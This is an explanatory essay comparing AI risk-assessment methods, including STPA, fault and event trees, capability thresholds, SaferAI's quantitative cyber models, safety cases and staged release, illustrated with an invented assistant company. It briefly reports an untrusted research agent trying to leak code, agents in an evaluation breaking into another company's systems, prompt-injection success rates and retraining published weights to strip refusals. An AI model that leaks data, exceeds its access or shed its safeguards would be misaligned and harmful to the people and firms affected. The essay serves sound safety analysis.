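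In guided "what if" methods, a team looks for ways a process might depart from its design. Hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), from the chemical industry, applies guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "reverse" to each flow in a plant. Less formal versions use prepared "what if" questions in a workshop. A team that asked "What if complaints arrive late?" might well discover the rollback problem. Leveson and Thomas object that such methods assume the intended design is correct. Ratings that arrive on time and in full do not deviate from the design, even if they measure the wrong thing.

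STPA and HAZOP may differ less than this objection suggests. STPA's four types of unsafe control action are a kind of guide word, and an experienced HAZOP team could ask what would happen if the committee approved the wrong version. The main difference is that in STPA the analyst asks these questions about every order, including those that managers give, and must then trace the beliefs and feedback behind each one.

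Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They refer readers to presentations at MIT workshops on STPA for details. Because they developed the method themselves, independent comparisons would be more convincing.

### Questions for the whole life of a system

A committee could analyse a system carefully before release and never revisit the analysis. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) proposes that teams question a system at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. Red teaming began as a military exercise in which one side played the enemy, but AI companies mostly use the term for attempts to make a model misbehave. Majumdar and colleagues want to revive the broader practice of challenging a plan's assumptions, starting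 with whether the problem needs AI.

At deployment, they want teams to test whether a rollback works and whether a failed update leaves at least part of the service running. They also want teams to check whether faulty distribution could leave users on different versions, and to ask how real users may behave differently than developers assumed. The invented company would therefore practise a rollback before releasing the new model.

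During maintenance, the questions are whether the company's monitoring would catch a slow decline in the quality of answers or only a crash, whether staff get so many false alarms that they ignore real ones, and whether the people who respond to incidents can tell if a problem concerns security, reliability or safety. The company also has to weigh the risk that a model may get worse if left alone against the risk that retraining it may introduce new faults or interrupt the service.

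At retirement, a team would ask what happens to stored data, who depends on the old system in ways that nobody recorded, and whether its successor covers every use. It would also ask what staff know about the old system's failures and whether that knowledge will be lost. Suppose a pharmacy built its chatbot on the invented company's old model, which always declined to suggest doses for children, so the pharmacy never needed to add its own check. If the new model answers those questions, retiring the old one removes a protection that the company may not have known it was providing.

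Majumdar and colleagues report no trial of their proposal, so there is no evidence yet that teams who follow it find more problems. They admit that coordinating across departments would be hard and that practices from cybersecurity may not transfer to AI systems, which behave probabilistically. The proposal also lacks an equivalent of STPA's procedure for working out questions from a diagram. It would be most useful as a reminder of which decisions the diagram should include.

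### Applications to AI

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) applied the method to a published scenario in which an AI company uses an agent for internal research, doesn't know whether it can trust the agent, and wants to stop it from leaking confidential code. Mylius focused on one loss and one of 18 hazards, and chose four unsafe control actions to trace to their causes.

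In one of them, the team in charge of safeguards detects an attempted leak but delays shutting the agent down. The causes are largely organisational. The company is under pressure to finish important research, the team believes closer monitoring will be enough, and security staff lack the authority to overrule research managers. In a more technical example, the system sends a command to clear the agent's memory, but a bug stops the command from working properly and no check confirms the result.

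The delayed shutdown closely resembles the late rollback. In both cases the company has a way to stop the harm, and a better model or better detection software would not make anyone act sooner. Mylius reports that AI companies' safety frameworks mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts as ways of finding hazards, but described no systematic method. He suggests using STPA to check what those frameworks cover. For example, if an emergency shutdown depends on information that nobody collects, the company needs to add monitoring.

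This was an exercise on paper, and it doesn't show that STPA would outperform what companies already do. The document Mylius analysed was never meant to be exhaustive, so it isn't surprising that he found gaps. No other team analysed the same scenario with a different method. Mylius doesn't claim that only STPA could have found these causes, and he recommends a trial on a real system with information from its developers.

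In earlier interviews, held between June and August 2022, Rismani and colleagues asked 30 practitioners at six companies what they thought of such methods. All of them worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning, but only two were engineers. The rest were mostly researchers, advisers and managers. The interviewer spent about five minutes introducing each method, using a car tyre as the example for FMEA and a new surgical technique for STPA. Interviewees then spent about ten minutes discussing how they might apply each method to a system they had assessed.

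The interviewees liked the structure of both FMEA and STPA. Some noted that FMEA gave them no systematic way to think about how people interact with a system, and many appreciated that STPA starts with the people affected and what they could lose. They were less confident that their companies would adopt either method. One product manager thought companies would have to "hire an entirely new type of person". Interviewees also said that product teams get credit for launches, that some ethical reviews are optional, and that the people who find a risk may have no power to act on it.

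The researchers acknowledge that these are first impressions from people without expertise in safety engineering. They are weak evidence of how well the methods work. The comments about incentives are more reliable, because the interviewees were describing their own jobs. An STPA diagram of their companies would have to include those incentives, since they affect whether anyone acts on a warning.

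### Borrowed methods and their preconditions

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argues that AI researchers have adopted safety and security techniques without the conditions that make them work. Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) suits hardware, where parts fail at random and engineers can measure how often. Software failures are systematic, meaning that a design flaw causes the same failure whenever the right conditions arise, until somebody changes the design. A hardware-style failure rate would therefore be little help in understanding a flaw in an AI model.

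Khlaaf objects to security threat modelling for a different reason. It is designed to protect the system, she argues, but some researchers use security scores to rank harms to the public. She accepts threat modelling as one part of a wider safety assessment, and Microsoft's 2026 guidance has since moved in that direction.

Her first objection doesn't apply to STPA, which needs no failure rates, and she names it among the techniques needed to analyse how parts of a complex system interact. But she thinks even system-safety methods have serious difficulties with AI. Safety engineers normally decide how much risk is tolerable and then use rigorous design methods to keep risk within that limit. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so these methods give much less assurance.

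General-purpose models add a further problem because nobody can assess every possible use. Khlaaf points out that aviation authorities certify a particular aircraft design and have no standard assessment for a "generic" vehicle. She proposes that developers define an operational design domain and assess each intended use separately. The term comes from self-driving cars and means the conditions in which a system is designed to work properly. Some of Rismani's interviewees had similar doubts about applying FMEA or STPA to language models without a defined application.

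The invented company would struggle to follow this advice. It could declare that its assistant isn't meant for medical emergencies, but some users would still ask about chest pain. But it could apply STPA to its own decisions without fully understanding the model, because it knows who sits on the release committee, how often they meet and what information they receive. Rismani's interviewees likewise thought it would be hard to draw a control diagram of a model, but they could see how to draw one of a company's internal processes.

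This only partly answers Khlaaf. The analysis of the replacement didn't require knowing how the model works inside, but it did require somebody to think of chest pain. STPA can show that the committee needs evidence about harmful answers from a source other than ratings, but it can't list all the harmful answers the company should test for. A well-organised committee could still approve a model with a serious fault nobody had imagined, which is a good reason to put at least as much effort into fast rollback as into approval.

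### Cost, expertise and ranking

A full analysis takes time, and AI companies update their models often. Mylius argues that a company can start with its most serious risks, and he cites a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months. Google concluded that the analysis would probably have prevented at least four major incidents if it had been done earlier. Falzone and Treynor Sloss say that later analyses each took "engineer-weeks of work", and that they found hundreds of scenarios before any caused an outage. These are Google's accounts of its own work, and its conclusion about the major incidents was a judgment made in hindsight, which is much easier than preventing an incident.

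Google's continued use of STPA is somewhat better evidence. In *STPA for Software Workshop*, Klein, Barroso and Holthaus (2026) say one engineer has spent five years applying STPA and a related method to dozens of critical internal systems. However, in Google SRE's podcast episode *The One with STPA, Jeffrey Snover, and Theo Klein*, Google's engineers say they are adapting "pure" STPA to make it more practical and efficient for commercial software, which suggests the original version was too demanding for everyday use.

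The invented company couldn't spend five months on every update, but it could reuse most of the first analysis, because the committee, its powers and its sources of information stay much the same from one version to the next. Mylius also expects companies to reuse much of the work across products. The invented company would still need to check whether the new version made any old assumption false, such as that higher ratings mean better answers.

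Reliance on experts is harder to avoid. Thomas (2024), in *STPA Scenarios New Approach*, says that becoming proficient requires training and practice with a qualified instructor. Mylius thinks someone who already works in system safety could learn enough within a few weeks, but many AI companies may have few such people. Thomas (2025), in *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, presents a more formal way to trace causes, meant to help beginners who get stuck and reviewers looking for gaps. But even an expert in the method wouldn't know that the support team files complaints by topic, so the company would need someone from that team to take part.

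STPA is weakest at ranking its findings, because it doesn't estimate how likely they are. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking each finding by the losses it could lead to. That puts injuries above unhappy customers, but it doesn't separate the unsafe approval from the late rollback, since both can injure people, and a full analysis might produce dozens more such findings. Mylius replies that expert judgement may be better than numbers when severe events have little or no history.

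He has a point, since numbers can give a false sense of precision. FMEA multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and detection to get a risk priority number, so a fatal fault that scores 10, 2 and 3 gets 60, the same as a minor nuisance that scores 3, 4 and 5. But the company still has to decide what to do first. Suppose it can afford doctors to review answers before approval or staff to order rollbacks at any hour, but not both. STPA can show what each would fix. To know which would prevent more injuries, the company needs at least a rough estimate of how often each problem would occur.

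## The threshold view, which traces paths to harm and sets limits in advance

The threshold view requires a developer to decide in advance what harm it would find unacceptable. Deciding early matters because a release committee that sees a worrying test result just before a launch, with customers waiting, has a strong incentive to explain the result away. The committee can still ignore a limit it agreed to months earlier, but someone will have to defend that choice.

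Frontier AI companies and risk modellers share this approach but disagree about what to limit. The companies mostly set capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which they have said they will add safeguards or hold back. SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, wants limits on the harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. The invented company that plans to publish model weights might adopt a capability threshold that rules out publishing any model able to guide a novice through making a known pathogen. Under SaferAI's approach, it might instead rule out publishing any model likely to add more than a stated sum to the world's yearly losses from cybercrime. If somebody can make good estimates, a limit on harm would also let the company rank its risks, which STPA cannot do.

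### From threat scenario to safeguard

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses severe risks and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the same basic structure in the 2025 policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each company sets thresholds, attaches safeguards to them, and tests whether its models have reached one. All three had revised their policies by May 2025, so the wording of a threshold can change from one model to the next.

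This approach starts with a threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum wants each scenario to specify the attacker, the attacker's tasks, the model abilities that would help, the weaknesses and techniques involved, and the likely impact. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, reduces such scenarios to a hazard, an event and a consequence. In one example, the hazard is a model with abilities useful for biological or chemical weapons, the event is the release of a biological or chemical agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death.

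The threshold sets how much help would be too much. SaferAI quotes one of OpenAI's thresholds in a summary of its own work, *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*. A model reaches this threshold if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and assistance is "counterfactual" if it goes beyond what that person could do with the tools available in 2021.

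To test whether a model has reached a threshold, companies can use a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks), ask experts to try to make the model behave harmfully, or run an uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without AI. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* is an uplift study of 157 people, commissioned by the UK's AI Security Institute. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the participants attempted cybersecurity challenges in a randomised trial designed to measure how much AI helps people who are not expert hackers. Murray and colleagues regard uplift studies and expert probing as the most comprehensive tests, but say both are expensive and produce results that apply only to the model tested, which newer models soon overtake. Benchmarks are cheaper and can be used on any model.

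When a model reaches the threshold, the company applies the safeguard it promised. It might block requests about pathogens, offer the model only to vetted customers, or keep the weights private.

This arrangement lets a developer test what its model does before anyone outside has used it, without having to guess how many terrorists there are or how competent they might be. SaferAI mainly objects that the company never measures the risk, so it can't tell how much a safeguard reduces it or whether the safeguard is enough. The wording is also open to interpretation. Two people could agree that novices completed a third more steps with the model's help and still disagree about whether the help was "meaningful". SaferAI adds that companies can easily revise such thresholds internally when they become inconvenient. A company could revise a numerical limit too, but would find it harder to claim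 that the limit had always meant something else.

### Event trees and fault trees

Both kinds of limit depend on a plausible path from hazard to harm. According to Touzet and colleagues, a well-formed risk scenario includes the event that starts it, the conditions that must already hold, the later events in causal order, the barriers that might stop them, and the final harm.

An event tree works forwards, with a branch at each point where a barrier could hold or fail. A fault tree works backwards from an outcome to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Causes joined by AND must all occur, while any one of the causes joined by OR is enough.

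Suppose training on user ratings has made the invented company's new model agree with people too readily. Some users ask it to support a dangerous choice, such as stopping a prescribed medicine without telling a doctor. The company draws a fault tree for the outcome "the assistant wrongly endorses such choices for a month". For this to happen, the new version must have the fault, AND the tests before release must miss it, AND the monitoring after release must miss it. The monitoring could fail because the support team doesn't sort complaints by model version, OR because nobody reads the weekly count.

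Engineers call the smallest combinations of causes that produce the outcome "minimal cut sets". One such set here is the fault, the missed test and the unsorted complaints. The company can stop this combination from producing the outcome by fixing any one of the three, and sorting complaints is probably the cheapest fix.

The tree can also mislead when probabilities are attached. If the tests and the monitoring each miss such a fault one time in five, both will miss it one time in 25, provided the failures are independent. But if both rely on user ratings, a fault that the tests miss will probably escape the monitoring too, and the true figure could be close to one in five. Touzet and colleagues therefore recommend Bayesian networks. These are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events leading to it, so an analyst can represent a shared cause explicitly.

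### An event tree for the model replacement

The company can use an event tree to choose between releasing the new version to everyone and trying it on a few users first. All the figures that follow are invented.

Each week 50,000 users seek support for a dangerous choice, and each gets one reply. The old version wrongly endorses the choice in 1% of replies, or 500 a week, and the new version in 3%, or 1,500 a week. A full release produces 1,000 extra wrong endorsements a week until the company notices and rolls it back.

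The tree starts with the release of the faulty version and has a single branch: does the company notice after the first week? If it doesn't, it notices after the fourth. With an 80% chance of noticing early, the expected number of extra wrong endorsements under a full release is:

0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 4,000 = 1,600

In the alternative plan, 5% of users get the new version for a week, which produces 50 extra wrong endorsements. If the company notices them, it cancels the release. If it doesn't, it releases the version to everyone, which produces another 1,000 a week for three weeks, for a total of 3,050.

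| Plan | Chance of noticing after week one | Extra replies if noticed | Extra replies if missed | Expected extra replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | 80% | 1,000 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| One-week trial | 80% | 50 | 3,050 | 650 |
| One-week trial | 50% | 50 | 3,050 | 1,550 |

The trial is much better than a full release if it is just as likely to reveal the fault, but nearly all of its advantage disappears if that chance falls to 50%. If the chance of noticing the fault during the trial is *p*, the expected number is 50*p* + 3,050(1 − *p*), or 3,050 − 3,000*p*. This equals the full release's 1,600 when *p* is about 48%, so the company would do better with a full release if *p* is lower than that.

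The fault could easily be that much harder to detect in a trial. Only 2,500 of the people seeking support for a dangerous choice would have the new version, and it would wrongly endorse 75 of them, compared with 25 under the old one. If the company waits for complaints, it may not notice 50 extra bad replies, though it would notice 1,000. If reviewers find and read all 2,500 conversations, they are very unlikely to miss a threefold increase. The tree therefore supports spending money on reviewers as well as on a slower rollout.

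The company can compare the plans without knowing how often a wrong endorsement leads to an injury. If one in 100 does, the expected injuries are 16 for the full release and 6.5 for the better trial, which leaves their ranking unchanged. But the company needs that rate to apply an absolute limit, such as no more than five expected injuries per update. Both plans exceed this limit if the new version has the fault. If the company believes that only one update in ten has such a fault, the expected injuries, as estimated before release, fall to 1.6 and 0.65, and both plans meet the limit. When the company sets the limit, it therefore has to specify whether to assume the fault is present.

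### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Safety engineers set limits in both ways. In a deterministic analysis, they assume that something has gone badly wrong and check whether the system can withstand it, so the result is a pass or a fail. Touzet and colleagues give the example of an airliner, which must still climb safely if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off, however rarely that happens. Nuclear regulators require a plant to withstand a list of severe accidents, such as a burst coolant pipe, and engineers assume that the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time.

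In a probabilistic analysis, engineers try to list every credible accident and estimate how often each would happen and how much harm it would do. They can then compare the result with a numerical limit. Murray and colleagues cite the US aviation regulator's rule that failures which would prevent a safe flight and landing must occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight by one aircraft. The US nuclear regulator's benchmark for damage to a reactor core is less than once in 10,000 years per reactor, which would permit almost one damaged core a century in a fleet of 100 reactors. A limit that seems strict for one reactor therefore looks looser for the whole country, as does a low error rate per message for a service with 10 million users.

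SaferAI uses nuclear history to argue that rough estimates are worth making. Regulators once held that physical barriers would contain even the worst accident. In 1966 experts recognised that a meltdown in a large reactor could breach those barriers, so regulators needed probabilities to argue that meltdowns were sufficiently unlikely. The first systematic study, published in 1975, met heavy criticism, and the regulator rejected part of it in 1979. Yet the study had found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators worried about, and the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 began with such minor events.

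This is encouraging, but reactor engineers could draw on component tests and records of past failures, and AI developers have few comparable records. The US Navy's programme for keeping submarines watertight is a less encouraging precedent. It doesn't accept probability estimates as grounds for certification, because nobody can verify them.

A capability threshold resembles a deterministic rule, since the safeguard applies however unlikely an attack is. But engineers can list the main accidents a reactor must survive, and nobody can do this for a general-purpose model. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge this but still want deterministic proofs of safety for the gravest risks. They say the probability of these risks must be zero, which is stricter than the rule for aircraft. They accept that such proofs are not possible for today's models and call for research into models that could be proved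 safe. Until that research succeeds, a developer that followed their rule to the letter could not deploy any model that posed one of those risks.

### Turning a scenario into an expected loss

SaferAI's 2025 method combines scenarios with estimates in six steps. Murray and colleagues developed it on cyber attacks, where companies already record their losses in money.

They first chose scenarios from 560 combinations of attacker, target and attack types. They discarded implausible ones, such as amateur hackers attacking well-guarded defence sites, and favoured those that had a record of harm or in which AI seemed likely to help attackers most.

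Next they break each scenario into four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from each success. They break down the chance of success by the steps of an attack, using ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of attacker behaviour. They include a step only if the attack would fail without it.

The third step is to estimate every factor as it would be without AI, using past incidents and published statistics. An expert then reviews these baseline figures. To test whether one reviewer was really checking them, the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent. The reviewer objected to all three.

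They then choose benchmarks that indicate how much a model might help, and ask experts to connect the benchmark scores to the factors. A typical question is how likely a criminal group would be to complete one step of an attack if it had a model that could solve tasks up to a certain difficulty. Each expert gives a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and a degree of confidence that the true value lies within that range. The experts discuss their answers and then estimate again.

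Finally, the researchers multiply the factors. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 100 criminal groups each attack 20 small firms a year, succeed 5% of the time and cause $200,000 of damage each time they succeed. The expected loss is $20 million a year. If AI attracts ten more groups, lets each group attack 30 firms, and raises the success rate to 8% and the damage to $220,000, the expected loss rises to about $58 million. No factor grows by more than 60%, but the total almost triples. A company that looked only at the success rate would miss most of the increase.

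Because the experts give ranges, a computer picks a value for each factor from one expert's range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times with different experts and values. This technique, called Monte Carlo simulation, produces a spread of possible losses that a developer can compare with a limit.

### Nine models of cyber attacks

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied the method to nine scenarios, including ransomware attacks on small firms and disruption of infrastructure. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to estimate one scenario, in which a moderately capable criminal group attacks a small or medium-sized firm with ransomware. The scenario had ten factors and five levels of difficulty, so each expert had to provide up to 50 sets of figures. SaferAI puts the cost at $10,000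 and the time at eight weeks.

To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers prompted a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five different security experts. One human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated losses were higher when attackers used the best AI of late 2025 than when they used none. The losses were significantly higher still with a hypothetical AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks. No single factor accounted for the increase across the scenarios, and AI didn't consistently favour either skilled or unskilled attackers.

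Human and simulated experts both assessed the ransomware scenario, and their probability estimates differed by 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the simulated experts' estimates were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the factors, the humans' estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones. The human experts also had trouble with the task. One put a factor at a third of its baseline value, apparently without taking the baseline into account, and another gave the same figure for every level of difficulty.

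Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and a tenfold disagreement about the same scenario is reason enough to follow that advice. They are more confident in comparisons between parts of a model. For example, attackers without AI found it harder to gain higher privileges on a computer than to move from one computer to another, but with the AI of late 2025, moving between computers was harder. A defender deciding where to spend money could use that finding, although it depends on the same nine experts.

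The cyber study is less useful for the invented company's decision about releasing its weights. It assumes that attackers have unrestricted access to AI and that defences stay as they are, so it estimates what happens when criminals have powerful AI. The company needs to know the marginal risk, which is what its own release would add to what attackers can already do with existing tools and rival models. The company could adapt the method by asking experts the same questions twice, first about attackers who reach the model through a monitored service and then about attackers who have their own copy.

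Such models are still rare. GovAI, a research centre, says that few published models explain how AI's cyber abilities might lead to harm. Its *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* examines one scenario in depth, in which AI helps attackers write self-spreading programs that damage data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. The shortage of such models is a serious gap in the evidence for any capability threshold, because a company needs some account of how an ability leads to harm to justify setting the threshold at one level rather than another.

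### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its writers divide a main claim into smaller claims and support each with arguments and evidence. They also look for "defeaters", conditions under which an argument would fail.

Suppose the invented company claims that its published weights would not help a novice make a pathogen. It argues that the model lacks the necessary knowledge, citing the model's failure on a set of laboratory questions. This argument would fail if somebody could retrain the model on the missing knowledge, so the company must retrain a copy and test it, or find another argument.

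Companies have started to include safety cases in their frameworks. Touzet and colleagues report that Anthropic's 2025 policy mentioned using "affirmative safety cases" to argue that the company had reduced risks to an acceptable level, and that Google DeepMind's policy proposed using safety cases to help decide how robust its safeguards should be.

Safety cases and risk models both consider what might go wrong, but they are built differently. A risk modeller follows events in order and tries to find the main ways harm could occur. Someone writing a safety case gathers the minimum evidence needed for a convincing argument that the system is safe, so they may never consider a path to harm that doesn't bear on the argument. Safety case writers also often replace a claim they can't test, such as "no novice could make a pathogen with this model", with one they can, such as "the model fails these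 questions". The second claim may be true even if the first is false.

Leveson has criticised safety cases for encouraging people to look for evidence that supports the conclusion they want. She suggests that the people who write them should try to show that the system is unsafe. Touzet and colleagues agree with much of this, but they advocate risk modelling. A sceptical reviewer who searches hard for defeaters would do much of what Leveson asks.

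Even if a company puts a number on its confidence in each claim, the safety case as a whole can remain doubtful. If the case depends on ten independent claims, and the company is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 60% sure that all ten are true. It is probably best for the company to model the risk first, then cite the results in its safety case as evidence that it has found and estimated the main hazards.

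### Whether the estimates are worth having

One commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* argued that SaferAI would get better answers by describing a new model to experts and asking them directly how much damage it would do in a year. The commenter said that multiplying narrow estimates leaves out considerations that could completely change the total: attackers would make many more attempts if attacks became very profitable, defenders would spend more as their losses grew, and governments or AI companies might step in.

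SaferAI replied that experts find narrow questions easier to reason about, and that experts who answer a broad question may each imagine a different scenario. It cited three older studies in which breaking a question into parts improved the estimates. But it conceded that combining the parts might undo the improvement, and that it had not compared the two approaches itself. It would like to use both and check one against the other.

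The commenter has the stronger case on accuracy, because estimating ten factors carefully does not make up for leaving out an eleventh that matters more. But a single total gives little help in choosing between safeguards. An expert might correctly predict that the new assistant would give about 1,600 extra bad replies, and the company would still not know whether to pay for a trial or for reviewers. It could work that out from the event tree, even with rough figures.

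Like FMEA's scores, a result such as "$58 million" can look more precise than it is, since it is calculated from a series of guesses. The method probably also understates rare, extreme losses, because the experts' ranges describe their uncertainty about an average. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend modelling extreme losses separately. SaferAI has not yet checked its predictions against real incidents.

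The case for numbers is that qualitative judgements are just as uncertain but harder to prove wrong. Almost any outcome would fit a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime, but if an analyst predicts ten times the damage and losses barely change, the model needs revising. Developers could also replace exact figures with broad bands, each covering a factor of about ten. Bands would separate a fault that might injure ten people from one that might injure a thousand, but would be too coarse to distinguish the two release plans, whose totals differ by less than a factor of three.

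A company cannot set a threshold for a danger it hasn't thought of, and SaferAI's choice of scenarios leans towards attacks that have happened before. The Frontier Model Forum says companies need to update their threat models regularly as attacks change and as AI alters the balance between attackers and defenders. Regular updates help with dangers that appear gradually. For dangers in which small failures interact or feed on one another, Chin recommends STPA, because a simple chain of events doesn't describe them well. The invented company could therefore use STPA to find out who might miss the rise in wrong endorsements, and an event tree to estimate how much harm each week's delay would cause.

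### The same model in different conditions

A capability threshold applies to what a model can do, but harm also depends on what the deployment lets it do. If the invented company tests only the bare model, connecting the assistant to email won't change its scores on tests of hacking or biology, so the new feature won't take it past any threshold.

Frontier frameworks also concentrate on extreme harms. Chin notes that companies typically assess abilities relevant to weapons of mass destruction, cyber attacks and loss of control over AI. The new version of the assistant could pass all of those tests and still endorse 1,500 dangerous choices a week.

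One argument for capability thresholds is that a sufficiently weak model is safe from some kinds of misuse in any conditions. If a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, even after retraining and with every available tool, it makes little difference who has access or through what channel. This argument becomes less useful as models improve, because more of them will have the dangerous ability. For those models, the company has to argue that its safeguards and access rules will hold, and these vary from one deployment to another.

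SaferAI's approach can account for deployment because analysts can include tools, access and defences as separate steps. But its cyber models rely on only two benchmarks for evidence about the AI, which SaferAI says is probably their main limitation. It is working on adding other evidence, such as realistic simulated networks and incident records.

The company could also set a limit for the deployment itself. Before it lets the assistant send email automatically, it could require that fewer than one in 1,000 simulated malicious messages make the assistant leak private mail. It would run that test on the finished product, with the real connector and permissions, and repeat it whenever either changed. To choose the rate, the company would need to estimate how many such messages attackers would send.

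## How far the risk of a release can be judged beforehand

A developer can measure how often simulated attacks succeed, but it has to guess how many real attackers will try and what methods they will invent. OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.79% of simulated prompt injections in outside content, up from 96.23%. About one attempt in 480 still succeeded. In real use, that could mean very few hijacked tasks or a great many, depending on how often attackers try and whether they use methods that OpenAI didn't simulate.

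Most people agree that tests before release miss some risks, but they disagree about what a developer should do next. Some think it should widen access gradually and learn from real use, while others think it must first rule out severe or irreversible harms.

### Learning from use or ruling out harm first

The argument for gradual exposure is partly statistical. If a fault appears once in a million conversations, testers who hold 10,000 conversations have about a 1% chance of seeing it. If the invented company's 10 million weekly users each have one conversation a week, they will run into it about ten times a week. Users also try things that no tester thought of, and banks, schools and email providers can't easily prepare for a system they have never encountered. A developer that waits may only postpone the surprises, then face them all at once with a more capable model.

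OpenAI calls its version of this approach "iterative deployment". Astra is a modest example, since OpenAI says that using the model internally shaped the monitoring it later applied to customers.

The argument for ruling out harm before release is that developers often learn from use only after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable if the first failures are small, visible and reversible. But if a model helps somebody release a pathogen, the first failure could kill thousands of people. Capable attackers also hide what they do, so a first month with no reported misuse may mean only that nobody noticed it. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor of complexity science quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, points out that nobody would ask whether a carmaker should knowingly release a car whose brakes sometimes fail.

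The comparison works well for a fault the developer already knows about, but is less helpful for one nobody has found. Fazl Barez, an AI governance researcher at Oxford quoted alongside Baronchelli, says that testing cannot reveal everything a model might do in a new situation. He concludes that developers need safeguards to detect when a model crosses a boundary and to intervene. The limits of testing could also be an argument for gradual exposure, but without those safeguards, a developer that widens access may learn very little from it, as in the invented company's trial release, when nobody was likely to notice the fault.

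For most releases, a developer could list the few harms it must rule out beforehand and learn about the rest from use. This compromise is hardest to apply when no test can rule out a harm on the list, or when the developer can't reverse the release.

### What a developer can see, limit and undo

Release options range from use by staff alone to weights that anyone can download. Each gives the developer a different amount of control afterwards.

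| Option | What the developer can observe | What it can limit | What it can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | All use, if it keeps and reads the logs | Users, tools and permissions | It can stop the model at once |
| Selected testers or customers | Most use, plus direct reports from people it knows | Who joins and which functions they get | It can end anyone's access |
| Public app | Conversations, within privacy rules, but little of what people do with the answers | Topics, volume of use and banned accounts | It can restore an old version or close the service |
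| Interface for other firms' software | Requests, but often not the final user or the product | Customers, volume of use and types of request | It can withdraw the model, though customers' products may break |
| Retraining through the developer's service | The training data and later requests | Which data it accepts and which retrained versions it runs | It can delete a retrained version |
| Published weights | Downloads from official sites and whatever others report | Licence terms, which criminals can ignore | It can't recall the copies |

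The last column covers access to the model, not harm already done. If an assistant sends private mail to a stranger, the stranger still knows the contents after the assistant is switched off. Even staff-only use can harm outsiders, as when agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into another company's systems. A hosted model can also become less exclusive, because rivals can train their own models on its answers (distillation).

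Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can delete the file from its own site but not the copies on other people's machines, and anyone with a copy can pass it on. The file doesn't include the filters and monitoring that run on the developer's servers. The model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests is part of the weights, but people can often remove it by retraining. If the developer later finds a fault, it can publish a corrected version, but anyone who has the faulty one can keep it.

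Honest users also benefit from this permanence. A business that had downloaded the invented company's old model could keep using it after the company retired it.

A company could release a model to its own staff first and then move down the table, checking the results at each step. However, it can't learn from a hosted service what people will do once they can retrain the model without supervision. A year of hosting without trouble is therefore useful evidence that it is safe to open the service to more people, but weak evidence that it is safe to publish the weights.

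### Marginal risk

Criminals already have other tools, so a harmful use of published weights doesn't by itself show that publishing them made the world more dangerous. What matters is the marginal risk, or what the release adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, propose a framework for assessing it. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the proceedings of a meeting at Columbia University, lists its six steps. The invented company could apply them to the worry that fraudsters will use its weights to befriend people online and then ask them for money:

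1. **Specify the threat.** A criminal group downloads the model, retrains it to stop refusing, and has it talk to hundreds of victims at once.
2. **Analyse the existing risk.** The group already runs such scams with paid staff and with models that other companies have published.
3. **Analyse the existing defences.** Some banks delay unusual payments, and dating sites remove fake profiles.
4. **Find evidence of added risk.** The company retrains a copy and compares it with the best model that people can already download. In a mock scam, 60 of 1,000 volunteers agree to pay when they talk to the existing model, and 66 of another 1,000 agree when they talk to the company's.
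5. **Consider how hard it is to defend against the added risk.** More banks could delay payments, which works whichever model wrote the messages. The company could not ban the group.
6. **State the uncertainty and assumptions.** The company assumes that volunteers behave like real victims and that the group can afford the computers it needs.

A difference of six people in groups of this size could easily be due to chance. The company could reasonably report that it found no clear increase, but not that it had shown there was none. It would also need to repeat the exercise for other threats, because a finding about romance scams doesn't carry over to pathogens. Banks' payment delays are no defence against pathogens, and a very small added probability of harm from them could outweigh every other item.

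The choice of baseline can change how risky a release appears. A policy brief summarised in the Columbia proceedings recommends comparing open models with closed models or existing technologies. If the invented company compares its weights with other downloadable models, they seem to add little risk. If it compares them with its own monitored service, they add more, because the service could detect an account that was courting hundreds of people and close it. The company should compare publishing the weights with not publishing them, in which case both its own service and its rivals' published models would still be available.

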